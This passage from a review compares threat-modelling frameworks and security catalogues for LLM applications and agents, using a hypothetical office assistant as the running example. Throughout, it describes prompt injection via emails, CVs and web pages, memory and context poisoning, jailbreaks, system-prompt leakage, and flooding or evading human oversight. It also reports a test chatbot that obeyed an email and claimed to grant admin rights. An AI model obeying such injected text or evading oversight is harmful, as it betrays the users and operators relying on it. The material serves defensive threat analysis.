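*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences, then applies STRIDE to four cases: a company training a model for a chatbot, a chatbot on the user's own device, a cloud application that calls a model, and an agent that assists a user. It keeps the names of the six categories but rewords their definitions. Tampering covers a model's inputs and outputs as well as its training data and the documents it retrieves. Information disclosure covers sensitive data that the model memorised, and elevation of privilege covers unauthorized control of the model.

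Instruction hijacking, context poisoning, model inversion and output manipulation all fit at least one of these definitions. But the definitions now require an adversary, whereas the 1999 memo also included accidents. If the staff assistant mistakenly sends the purchase order to the wrong supplier, that is information disclosure under the memo but falls outside the reworded list.

In the tables for the cloud application and the agent, 18 of the 25 risks belong to more than one STRIDE category. Three of these risks involve a system that follows instructions hidden in outside content. Moia and colleagues classify all three as tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They use only those categories when the instructions come from a web page, but add elevation of privilege when instructions in an email make an agent run code, and spoofing when an attacker hides spoken commands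 in sound that people can't perceive. Each choice is defensible, but assigning a risk to three or four of the six categories doesn't narrow down the defences much.

They also missed some cases of tampering, despite the wider definition. Their entry for manipulated documents describes an insider, or an intruder who has stolen a developer's credentials or got past the security. It doesn't cover the printer supplier who uploads a false contract summary to a folder he is allowed to use. They did recognise the misuse of permitted access in another entry, where users give false feedback that later trains the model.

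*Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) keeps STRIDE and combines it with DREAD, which rates a threat by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. These ratings only help a team rank the threats it has already found.

Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE still works for AI, which breaks only the assumption that systems have fixed roles. Its example is an agent that books flights for a company's staff. In the simplest version, the agent looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database, makes no decisions and contacts nobody outside. Bishop Fox goes through the six categories and concludes that an ordinary program doing the same job would face materially the same threats. This is nearly right, but if employees write their own profiles, one of them could include an instruction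 to reveal a colleague's details, which the agent might follow and an ordinary program would only display. The conclusion therefore holds only if ordinary code limits what the agent's model can look up.

In a fuller version, the agent also uses vendors' booking systems and the company's approval process. A vendor's response could tell the agent to skip the approval. A vendor could also make a costlier flight look cheapest by moving part of its price into fees, without giving any instruction or stating anything false. Bishop Fox recommends MAESTRO, a framework organised by layers, for this version, and both STRIDE and MAESTRO for a whole enterprise.

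The same article claims that STRIDE "breaks down" for agents, because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. This matters less than it seems, because a process already gets all six categories on the STRIDE-per-element chart, and treating the agent as other kinds of element adds none. The analyst still needs to consider what the agent might do to the rest of the system as well as what others might do to the agent. Bishop Fox's own analysis of the simplest version does this by considering whether the agent could tamper with the database or deny having opened it.

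### Giving the categories new meanings

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, replace each category with a threat specific to AI.

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to a well-known model and records the code that users submit |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a backdoor in training data |
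| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Someone disables the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | An attacker queries a medical model repeatedly to reconstruct patient data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | An attacker designs inputs that use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak gets the model to write forbidden content |

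These examples are more concrete than STRIDE's definitions, which should help an analyst who is new to AI. They are also much narrower. Someone could still log in to the staff assistant with the employee's password, but nobody would think of that from reading "model impersonation", so the team would also have to go through ordinary STRIDE.

The category "alignment bypass" suits jailbreaking better than instruction hijacking, which often involves nothing that safety training forbids. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz nevertheless put indirect prompt injection there. Their version of tampering involves a permanent change in behaviour, with training data as the example, so a false document in a retrieval store fits only loosely.

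They tested the framework on a Llama-3-8b chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed the retrieved text in tags that marked it as a user's email. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

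This result is evidence about the two mitigations on one small model. A team could have chosen the same mitigations from any guide to prompt injection, and the experiment had no comparison group that modelled the chatbot without STRIDE-AI. All five kinds of attack work through prompts, so the experiment did not test the categories for model impersonation, poisoning, provenance loss, inversion or resource exhaustion.

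Each kind of attack had 30 runs, but the reported rates include 85% and 15%, which would be 25.5 and 4.5 successes. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would explain this, since 25 and 26 successes would both become 85%. Counting partial successes as half would also explain it, although the paper describes each response as either a success or not. The fall is far too large to be explained by rounding, but readers can't calculate how precise the rates are without the counts.

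The drop in direct jailbreaks from 70% to 10% is also odd, because users type these into the chat and both mitigations apply to retrieved text. Perhaps the testers also delivered the jailbreaks by email, or changed more of the system prompt than they described.

In the paper's most striking example, an email tells the chatbot to make a customer an administrator, and the chatbot replies that it has done so and prints a list of users and passwords. The paper mentions no tool that would have let the chatbot change anyone's privileges, and the test used no real user data. The chatbot may have made up its reply, in which case it obeyed the wrong person but did not make anyone an administrator.

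Mauri and Damiani introduced an earlier method, also called STRIDE-AI, in 2021 and published a longer paper on it in 2022. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a method that starts from the assets of a machine-learning system, such as its datasets and training environment. The text of *ASTRIDE* credits the method to Zhou and colleagues, but the reference list has the right names. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't cite the earlier method, so a team that reads about "STRIDE-AI" needs to check which one the writer means.

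### Adding categories

Bandara and colleagues propose ASTRIDE, which keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and "reasoning subversion", which means interfering with how an agent reaches its decisions.

ASTRIDE is also software that produces a threat model from a system diagram. Several vision models each list the threats they find in the diagram, and a language model combines the lists. The team trained the vision models on about 1,200 diagrams that it had generated automatically and labelled with threats and mitigations.

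Bandara and colleagues' evaluation consists of training curves and example outputs. The curves track loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. Loss was up to three times as high on diagrams outside the training set as on those in it. They recognise this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its examples. In one example output, a model detected only prompt injection before training, but also detected context poisoning and an unsafe tool call afterwards.

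That improvement is hard to interpret, because a model trained on diagrams labelled with these threats may learn to mention them whenever it sees an agent. A fair test would count missed threats and false alarms. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the diagrams for testing but report neither count, so their claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy has little support. They also did not test whether the extra letter helps a human analyst.

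Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, adds two categories to STRIDE, "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the article, but Novack works for the vendor Aiceberg and the categories are not an Alliance standard. He estimates that 7 of 25 threats in OWASP's lists can fall into the new categories, which implies that at least 18 fit STRIDE's existing ones.

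Lack of Accountability means that an agent acts without clear governance or ownership, so it is hard to determine who is responsible. This differs from repudiation. If the company has a complete log of how the staff assistant approved an inflated invoice, nobody can deny what happened, but the finance department and the team that runs the assistant may still blame each other. The remedy is to name someone responsible before the assistant goes into use, whereas a team thinking about repudiation would probably improve its logs.

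Misunderstanding means that a model reaches an undesirable assessment because it lacks context or because someone interfered. This definition has the advantage of including accidents, but the two causes call for different defences. A model that lacks context needs more documents, but adding documents could make matters worse if an attacker wrote some of them.

### Sorting by domain or by layer

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) organise threats by the distinctive features of agents, which reason, remember, act, deal with other parties and need oversight. Their framework, ATFAA, groups nine threats into five domains and also gives each threat a STRIDE label.

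| Domain | Threat | STRIDE label |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Reasoning path hijacking | Tampering |
| Cognitive architecture | Corruption or drift of the agent's goals | Tampering |
| Temporal persistence | Poisoned knowledge or memory, and belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure |
| Operational execution | Unauthorized actions | Elevation of privilege |
| Operational execution | Manipulation of computing resources | Denial of service |
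| Trust boundaries | Identity spoofing | Spoofing |
| Trust boundaries | Exploiting people's trust in the agent | Spoofing |
| Governance | Flooding human oversight | Denial of service |
| Governance | Evading oversight and obscuring responsibility | Repudiation |

The labels show that STRIDE can accommodate all nine threats, although Narajala and Narayan argue that agents need a new framework. The stronger argument for ATFAA is that its descriptions could help an analyst find threats that the labels alone would not. In a flooding attack, for instance, someone overwhelms human reviewers with trivial alerts or requests until they miss a harmful one. The printer supplier could send dozens of emails that each lead the staff assistant to propose a harmless reply, then send the one that asks for competitors' quotations. Denial of service is a reasonable label for this, but most analysts would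 associate that label with overloaded servers, and the STRIDE-per-element chart doesn't list it as a threat to outside parties such as the employee.

A "belief loop" is a false memory that an agent later cites as evidence that the memory is true, as the staff assistant did with its notes on the price rise. The tampering label may have misled the framework's designers here. Their main defence against poisoned memory is integrity verification, including cryptographic checks on stored entries. Like a checksum, those checks would pass a false note that the assistant wrote itself.

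Narajala and Narayan based ATFAA on published research, known incidents, their own analysis of how agents work and a review by seven security researchers and practitioners. They describe the framework as mainly theoretical and call for tests against real agents. The reviewers can weed out implausible threats, but their approval doesn't show that the list would help other analysts find more threats. The risk ratings give a team little help in ranking the threats, because seven of the nine have a high or very high likelihood. The scale that the paper defines also doesn't include "very high".

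Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but says it is too narrow to cover threats such as data poisoning and doesn't explicitly consider interactions between agents. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an AI system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other applications. A team using MAESTRO works through each layer's list of threats, then looks for attacks that cross layers. For example, an intruder might break into the infrastructure, plant data in an agent's store and so corrupt the next version of the model.

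Many of MAESTRO's entries are STRIDE threats assigned to its layers. Denial of service appears in four of the seven layers, data tampering in one and repudiation in another. MAESTRO mainly adds named attacks on models. It lists model inversion under data operations and membership inference under foundation models, so a team that uses it is unlikely to overlook what a model may have learned from the company's mail.

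It is weaker on instruction hijacking. Prompt injection is not in any of the seven lists, though the ecosystem layer includes goal manipulation and tool misuse, which are similar. Huang names prompt injection only in a separate set of design patterns, as the threat to agents that hold open-ended conversations. The staff assistant looks more like the "task-oriented" pattern, for which Huang lists only one threat, an overload of requests.

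Layers don't guarantee that analysts will agree, either. In its flight-booking example, Bishop Fox considers an agent with so much access that it could change travel approvals. It puts this problem under security and compliance in one part of its article and under deployment and infrastructure in another. Huang's own list for security and compliance instead covers AI agents that a company uses as security tools. Huang's article doesn't evaluate the framework.

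### A separate list for the model

Shostack (2026) leaves STRIDE as it is and offers a second list, *PHANTOM-B*, for the parts of a system that involve a language model. In his example, a company downloads a model from Hugging Face and builds a product around it. The team applies STRIDE to the whole system diagram, including the download, and PHANTOM-B only to the model and the front end that calls it.

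The name stands for eight threats. For the staff assistant, they might lead to the following questions.

| Threat | Question about the staff assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Could a supplier's email give it instructions? |
| Hallucination | What happens if it invents an invoice total? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we expecting it to respect "do not send confidential files" as a conscientious colleague would? |
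| Non-explainability | Could we explain to an auditor why it approved this invoice? |
| Training issues | What might it have learned from bad or poisoned data? |
| Over-reliance | Will the employee pay without checking? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we analysed the mail server and the document store in the ordinary way? |
| Biases | Does it trust some suppliers less because of their names? |

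These questions cover harms that involve no attacker, such as someone believing a wrong answer, which STRIDE handles worst. They also cover injections that look harmless. In a comment on his website, for example, Shostack asks any language model summarising the page to praise his training courses. PHANTOM-B classes this as a prompt injection, but STRIDE has no natural place for it or for the hotel that wanted its swimming pool mentioned.

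Another of Shostack's examples shows that an injection need not contain a command. An employee submits an expense claim with a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her staff's out-of-policy expenses than to argue. If a model decides the claim and the company has no other controls, Shostack expects the model to approve a stay at the Ritz. A filter that looks for instructions might not flag the story.

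PHANTOM-B has no entry for model inversion. Shostack wrote it for companies that call a model and deliberately left out threats to those who train one. This scope suits a company that uses a vendor's model unchanged, but a company that fine-tunes the model on its own mail both calls and trains a model. Shostack also asks whether the team controls the data the model can access and where that data can go, which might lead an analyst to consider the mail used for fine-tuning. No entry clearly covers a false document in a retrieval store either. "Training issues" concerns data the model learned from, and a plain false statement contains no injected instruction.

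Shostack rates his own list as easy to learn and use but low in detail. He rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn, though he did not evaluate its threats. He sells training in threat modelling, so he has a financial interest in the comparison. He advises readers to try PHANTOM-B but reports no test of it.

### Where each proposal puts the four threats

An asterisk marks a placement that follows from a proposal's definitions but that its author does not state.

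| Proposal | Instruction hijacking | Context poisoning | Model inversion | Output manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE with reworded definitions | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, with others in some cases | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service | Information disclosure | Tampering* |
| STRIDE-AI (2026) | Elevation of privilege | Tampering* | Information disclosure | No category |
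| ASTRIDE | A | A | Information disclosure* | A for unsafe tool calls, otherwise none |
| STRIDE with Novack's two categories | Misunderstanding* | Misunderstanding* or tampering* | Information disclosure* | Misunderstanding* |
| ATFAA | Tampering or elevation of privilege | Tampering and information disclosure | No entry | Spoofing, when it deceives a person |
| MAESTRO | Agent ecosystem* | Data operations | Data operations | Foundation models* |
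| PHANTOM-B | Prompt injection | Prompt injection*, but none for a plain false statement | No entry | Prompt injection or over-reliance |

The proposals disagree least about model inversion. Every proposal that keeps STRIDE's categories and includes inversion classifies it as information disclosure. They disagree substantially about instruction hijacking. STRIDE-AI treats it as elevation of privilege, while ATFAA treats a hijacked line of reasoning as tampering and a resulting action as elevation of privilege. A team that moved from one framework to the other would have to relabel its old analyses before comparing them with new ones.

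The proposals cover output manipulation least well. STRIDE-AI mentions it among attacks on the application but gives it no category. MAESTRO covers it only if a misleading web page counts as an "adversarial example", which usually means an input crafted to fool a model. ATFAA's entry on exploiting people's trust comes closest to covering the employee who pays an invoice because the assistant called it correct.

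### Prompts or categories

Shostack intends PHANTOM-B as a set of prompts rather than categories. An analyst starts from a general threat, such as prompt injection, and looks for specific cases of it in the system. A threat may fit no entry or several, but this does no harm because the analyst has already found it. Hernan and colleagues gave similar advice about STRIDE.

If the same is true of STRIDE, the usual complaint that AI threats don't fit it is much weaker. An analyst could file the supplier's email under spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege, and the overlap doesn't matter as long as at least one of those words makes her think of the email. The complaint still partly holds, because an analyst who doesn't already know about prompt injection may miss the email when she considers elevation of privilege, since STRIDE's wording brings older examples to mind.

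This way of using a list also explains why PHANTOM-B's entries differ so much in kind. Prompt injection is a technique, hallucination is a fault in a model's output, anthropomorphization is a mistake people make about models, and missing security engineering is an omission. Some entries also overlap. An invented invoice total that an employee pays belongs under both hallucination and over-reliance, which would be a flaw in a set of categories but gives an analyst using the entries as prompts two chances to notice the problem.

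However, teams also use these lists to sort threats, for instance when they choose a defence based on a threat's label. PHANTOM-B deliberately includes no defences. A team that finds instruction hijacking with it still has to work out that limiting the assistant's privileges would help, whereas STRIDE's label "elevation of privilege" would have suggested that defence.

Shostack's argument could also protect any list from criticism, since a threat that doesn't fit would never count against it. The test for a list of prompts should therefore be whether people who use it find more threats than people who don't. There is no evidence yet that people find more threats with PHANTOM-B than without it.

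Specific prompts may also go out of date sooner. Shostack acknowledges that PHANTOM-B reflects how companies built and deployed AI systems in 2026. STRIDE's categories describe effects, such as data reaching the wrong person, and have remained usable since 1999 even as attack techniques changed. A team that adopts a list of current techniques will probably need to revise it.

### One category for everything to do with AI

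ASTRIDE's "A" is the simplest way to extend STRIDE, but by itself it gives an analyst little help. When she reaches the model in the staff assistant, she now asks a seventh question, whether an AI-specific attack could occur there. She can name prompt injection and context poisoning only if she already knows about them, because the question doesn't identify specific attacks. It may still stop her from treating the model as an ordinary program, which is a small benefit.

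The letter A would probably improve agreement about prompt injection, because two analysts who might have chosen spoofing and tampering would both choose A. But they would agree only because the label is less informative. They could also start to disagree about other threats, such as a false note in the assistant's memory. This is context poisoning, which belongs under A, but many analysts would still call it tampering because it is unauthorized data in a store.

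A single "AI-specific" category is least useful for choosing a defence, because instruction hijacking, poisoned memory and unsafe tool calls need different controls and the label doesn't indicate which. It may also lead a company to assign every threat in the category to its AI specialists, when the people who run the mail server and set document permissions could do more about most of them.

ASTRIDE's software doesn't rely on the added letter A. The instructions to its final language model list prompt injection, context poisoning, reasoning subversion and unsafe tool invocation separately, and give "Spoofing, Prompt Injection, etc." as examples of threat categories. The software can therefore label a threat with its specific name instead of the general heading. A human analyst could do the same by writing the four names next to the AI model on an ordinary STRIDE chart and adding model inversion,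 which ASTRIDE's list leaves out.

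## How other security catalogues classify the same threats

Suppose testers hired by the company get the staff assistant to email a competitor's quotation to an outsider. The testers may report this under a technique from MITRE ATLAS. The vendor that fixes the software may file it under a weakness in the CWE catalogue, and the company's lawyers may ask whether the EU AI Act requires protection against it. Their labels differ because ATLAS sorts attackers' techniques, CWE sorts software flaws and the Act sets out legal duties. Of two other well-known catalogues, one sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the other lists the risks that practitioners consider most pressing.

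### The attacker's goal

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this edition of the taxonomy in March 2025. For generative models, the taxonomy distinguishes four goals: disrupting the system (availability), making it work against its intended objectives (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy) and getting around the owner's limits on its use (misuse). It lists supply-chain attacks separately.

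The same technique can serve several goals, so it appears several times. Direct prompt injection is under all four goals and indirect prompt injection under the first three. The printer supplier's email attacks privacy if it asks for competitors' quotations, and integrity if it tells the assistant to call his invoice correct. It attacks availability if it makes the assistant carry out a long, pointless task before each answer, or replace letters with lookalikes so that later tool calls fail. (NIST's page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so some placements may change.)

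NIST's taxonomy defines "integrity" more broadly than STRIDE, where tampering means modifying data or code without authority. In NIST's taxonomy, an attacker can violate integrity just by making the system misperform and produce output that suits the attacker. Examples include wrong summaries, hidden sources and recommendations of fraudulent products. The taxonomy therefore covers the employee who pays an invoice on the assistant's bad advice, a case that is hard to fit into any STRIDE category.

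Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker can control. An attacker may be able to query the model, or to change the resources it reads, its training data or the model itself. The supplier has "resource control" because the assistant reads his mail, but he can't query the model as a curious employee can. This classification helps a team work out who could carry out which attack. For example, a membership test requires querying the model and seeing its answers, which rules out the supplier unless he finds a way to do both through the assistant.

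The taxonomy lists model inversion under predictive models, as a form of data reconstruction. Its index for generative models lists data extraction instead, which reflects how researchers attack language models in practice. The taxonomy also includes property inference, in which an attacker learns something about the training data as a whole. For example, an employee might estimate what share of the company's old mail consisted of complaints, without learning who complained. Several studies found that differential privacy did not prevent this, as one would expect, since it limits what a model reveals about single records.

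The taxonomy doesn't cover failures without an adversary, such as the assistant sending the purchase order to the wrong supplier by mistake.

### The attacker's technique

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has maintained ATLAS since 2020. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues during an attack. Most tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusions.

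The theft of the quotations can pass through several of these stages. The supplier gains initial access when his email enters the context, and execution when the assistant obeys it. If the assistant saves his instruction in its memory, he also gains persistence. The search for quotations is collection, and sending them to him is exfiltration. An analyst who follows these stages sees the whole sequence, which STRIDE per element can miss because each step looks acceptable by itself.

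MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes a technique that can serve several of these stages. It can give an attacker a foothold, bypass the model's defences or let the attacker issue privileged commands, and its effects can last for a whole session. But insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists it only under the execution tactic. If the official matrix does the same, a team that looks only at initial access could miss it. Execution is also an awkward fit, because ATLAS defines it as the adversary's code running on a system, and the supplier's English sentence is code only in a loose sense.

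Context poisoning has at least three entries in ATLAS:

- MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers persistent changes to an agent's behaviour through its memory or an ongoing conversation.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content placed where an agent's tools will retrieve it, such as a document in a shared folder.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to the tools themselves, including their descriptions and outputs.

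These distinctions are useful because different people control the memory, the folder and the tools. However, the tool entry covers only the compromise of benign tools that the agent already uses. If a tool was malicious from its first version, as most of the servers flagged in Ox Security's survey were, a tester would have to report it under a supply-chain technique.

One attack can also need two entries. According to MITRE's *Memory*, an attacker can plant a memory through direct or indirect prompt injection. A tester who plants a false preference by email would therefore record the injection as the method and the poisoned memory as the result.

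### The risks on OWASP's two lists

The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists risks in software built on language models, and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, does the same for agents. Both lists are meant to draw developers' attention to important problems, so OWASP doesn't need to sort the entries by one principle. On the first list, prompt injection is a technique, misinformation is a harmful result, and "excessive agency" is the design mistake of giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

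Shostack objects that some of OWASP's entries are special cases of others. System prompt leakage seems to be an example, since it is one way of disclosing sensitive information, which has its own entry. A company that counts problems by entry could count a leaked prompt containing a password twice, or arbitrarily assign it to one of the two.

Listing system prompt leakage separately can still help. Developers sometimes put passwords in a system prompt or rely on its secrecy to enforce a rule. OWASP advises against both, but a team that considered only customer data under "sensitive information disclosure" might overlook them. The overlap helps remind developers of such threats, much like the overlap between hallucination and over-reliance in Shostack's own PHANTOM-B. His objection is stronger when a company uses the Top 10 to sort or count threats.

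The agentic list divides attacks into narrower categories. The supplier's email counts as agent goal hijack when the assistant adopts his aim, and as tool misuse when it sends him the quotations. It counts as memory and context poisoning if the assistant saves a false note. The list's rogue agents entry fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face with no outsider directing them. NIST's taxonomy excludes such cases unless an adversary caused them.

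### The flaw in the software

CWE, which MITRE also maintains, describes mistakes that developers make. Its entries for prompt injection (CWE-1427) and for failing to validate a generative model's output (CWE-1426) both date from 2024.

Vulnerability records use the first of these inconsistently, as those for GitLab, Eclipse Theia and EchoLeak showed. Theia's record lists two classes, prompt injection and functionality from an untrusted source, which suggest different repairs. One is to stop a repository's text from acting as instructions to the model, and the other to stop loading instructions from repositories that nobody has checked.

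In the CWE hierarchy, prompt injection is a type of command injection (CWE-77), which is a type of general injection (CWE-74). EchoLeak's record changed from command injection to general injection, which moved it further from the entry for prompt injection. A count of everything under CWE-74 will include EchoLeak, along with every SQL injection.

Some AI threats involve no obvious mistake in the code. When the printer supplier uploads a false contract summary, the folder accepts a file from an authorised user and the search returns a relevant document. A developer could call the failure to check the supplier's claim a flaw, but would struggle to identify the faulty line of code. Model inversion is similar because the model leaks information by answering permitted questions.

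### The legal duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The staff assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a system that scores job applicants, such as the recruiter's system that reads a hidden line in a CV, generally is.

The article requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model flaws are not attacks. Data poisoning here means manipulating the training data, so it doesn't include a false document that a model reads later.

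Prompt injection isn't named either. The hidden line in the CV could count as an input designed to make the model err, because it leads the model to give the candidate a score he doesn't deserve. That score is an error even though the model did what the line told it to do, because its task was to assess the candidate.

The article also requires more broadly that systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement fits the hidden line better, but it raises the same question about authority as STRIDE's definition of tampering. The candidate was allowed to submit a CV, but the sensible reading is that he had no authority to choose his own score.

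Unlike NIST's taxonomy, the article also covers accidents. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems.

### The threats in all five catalogues

The table gives the closest entries. An asterisk marks a placement that fits the catalogue's wording but that the catalogue doesn't state.

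| Threat | Goal (NIST) | Technique (ATLAS) | Risk (OWASP) | Flaw (CWE) | Duty (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hijacking | Prompt injection, under three or four goals | LLM prompt injection | Prompt injection; agent goal hijack | CWE-1427, or general injection | Inputs that make a model err* |
| Context poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Context, tool data or tool poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses; memory and context poisoning | General entries only | Altering outputs* |
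| Training-data poisoning | Data poisoning | Poison training data | Data and model poisoning | General entries only | Data poisoning |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction, for predictive models | Invert AI model | Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of sensitive information* | Confidentiality attacks |
| Data theft through tools | Compromising connected resources | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Excessive agency; tool misuse | CWE-1427, or general injection | Confidentiality attacks* |
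| Output that harms a program | Integrity violation* | Execution* | Improper output handling; unexpected code execution | CWE-1426, or code injection | Altering outputs* |
| Output that misleads a person | Misaligned outputs | External harms* | Misinformation; human-agent trust exploitation | No clear entry | Altering outputs* |
| Mistake with no attacker | Out of scope | Out of scope | Excessive agency; misinformation | CWE-1426, if code should have caught it* | Errors and faults |

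Training-data poisoning has roughly the same name in NIST, ATLAS, OWASP and the Act. Researchers had studied it for years before companies gave language models tools and memory. The catalogues differ most on context poisoning, which NIST includes under prompt injection and ATLAS divides by where the attacker puts the content.

The table also shows why the OWASP lists are useful to a team that has considered only attackers. OWASP's "excessive agency" entry covers an assistant that can send any document to anyone, whether it misdirects one because of an injected sentence or because two suppliers have similar names. NIST and ATLAS deal only with adversaries, so neither has an entry for the accidental case.

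### What each catalogue is good for

STRIDE is most useful while the company is designing the staff assistant, because the team can ask who might alter the assistant's memory before writing any code for it. CWE would be of limited help at that stage, since there isn't yet a flaw to classify. ATLAS would provide a long list of techniques but no way to go through the team's own diagram.

ATLAS becomes more useful once there is a working system to test. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which MITRE and companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also wrote code that imitates attacks. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and testers can choose which model to attack. A tester can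 run such a scenario against the staff assistant and check whether the company's monitoring detects it.

MITRE also labels each technique by maturity: "feasible" if it might work, "demonstrated" if researchers have shown that it works, and "realized" if attackers have used it. Prompt injection is labelled "realized", according to insidejob's copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite an ATLAS case study about VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, in which someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware so that the service would misclassify the whole family. A team that has read about this is more likely to consider who can feed examples to its own model.

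ATLAS is less developed as a guide to defences. It lists mitigations, including more than ten that the project added. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to defences through the files, messages and other artifacts they involve. But MITRE had defined no artifacts there for prompt injection or context poisoning.

CWE is best for describing a flaw to the people who must fix it. A developer who reads that the assistant's output reaches a database command unchecked knows roughly what to change. The catalogue could also help count flaws across products, but only if the people who fill in the records choose the same class for the same kind of flaw. They don't yet do this for prompt injection.

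NIST's taxonomy provides good definitions for a contract or a research paper. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets out what a company must be able to justify to a regulator, though the phrase "where appropriate" lets the company decide how much protection is enough. A company that checked only for the attacks named in Article 15 could easily overlook attacks on the assistant's memory.

### A translation that changes the threat

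Companies often want a table that converts one catalogue's codes into another's, so that a tester's report can go straight into the vendor's records. Such a table helps people find related entries but is less reliable for converting codes, as the supplier's false contract summary shows.

The summary contains no instruction, but ATLAS classifies it as tool data poisoning, an entry that explicitly includes false information as well as injected instructions. The closest match in NIST's taxonomy is knowledge-base poisoning, listed as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection corresponds to prompt injection on OWASP's list, which in turn corresponds to CWE-1427.

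Each of these steps is reasonable, but the developer at the end receives a report of prompt injection. She may add a filter that looks for instructions in retrieved documents, but the false summary will pass it. The company needed to check the summary against the signed contract instead.

NIST's term can't be translated into MITRE's either. MITRE's *Indirect*, the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection, covers malicious prompts that reach a model through a separate data channel. It doesn't cover documents that are false but contain no malicious prompt. Two entries that each overlap with a third may have nothing in common.

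NIST's index uses the code NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, but the body of the document uses it for direct prompting attacks, a larger group including jailbreaks that involve no developer prompt. If a tester records only the code, the vendor can't tell whether the developer's instructions or the model's own safety training failed.

Listing attackers' goals separately from their techniques doesn't always make the goal of an attack clear. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, separate 19 attacker objectives from 40 techniques but assign each technique to one objective. Direct prompt injection, for example, comes under goal hijacking. They warn that a technique often supports several objectives, but a reader who sees only the technique's code won't know this. An employee who uses direct injection to read the system prompt may have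 no interest in changing the assistant's goal.

OWASP does this better in its AI Exchange, a catalogue separate from the two Top 10 lists. It compares its recommended controls with those in ISO 27002, an international standard for information security, and notes where each match falls short. For example, the standard covers logging but doesn't detail the AI attack patterns that a log should reveal. OWASP also says the standard has no control for limiting how often someone may query a model.

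The company could add similar notes to its own records. Beside the code for tool data poisoning, the tester could write that an authorised supplier uploaded a false statement containing no instructions, and that the assistant relied on it to approve an invoice. A developer who reads that note is unlikely to respond by filtering for instructions, whichever code comes with it.

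## Whether the choice of taxonomy changes what analysts find

Translating a threat from one catalogue's terms into another's helps only after somebody has noticed the threat. The staff assistant can show how much an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection would find using STRIDE's questions. Several recent papers measure what a taxonomy covers, but most compare one list with another and don't study analysts at work.

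### Forty questions about the staff assistant

Suppose the analyst knows conventional software well. She works through the STRIDE-per-element chart for the staff assistant and notes a threat for each of the forty questions.

| Part of the diagram | Questions | Threats she notes |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2 | Someone logs in with her password; she denies approving a message |
| Correspondent | 2 | Someone forges a supplier's address to send a false invoice; a supplier denies sending a real one |
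| Application | 6 | A fake login page; altered code; missing logs; error messages that reveal data; a flood of mail; a bug that gives a user an administrator's powers |
| Model | 6 | A fake model service; a swapped model file; no record of answers; a copied model file; requests long enough to exhaust it; an intruder on its server |
| Documents | 3 | False or altered files; files opened without permission; deleted files |
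| Memory | 3 | An intruder edits the notes; the wrong employee sees them; the disk fills up |
| Incoming and outgoing mail | 6 | Someone alters, reads or blocks messages on the way |
| Four internal flows | 12 | An intruder on the network alters, reads or blocks the data |

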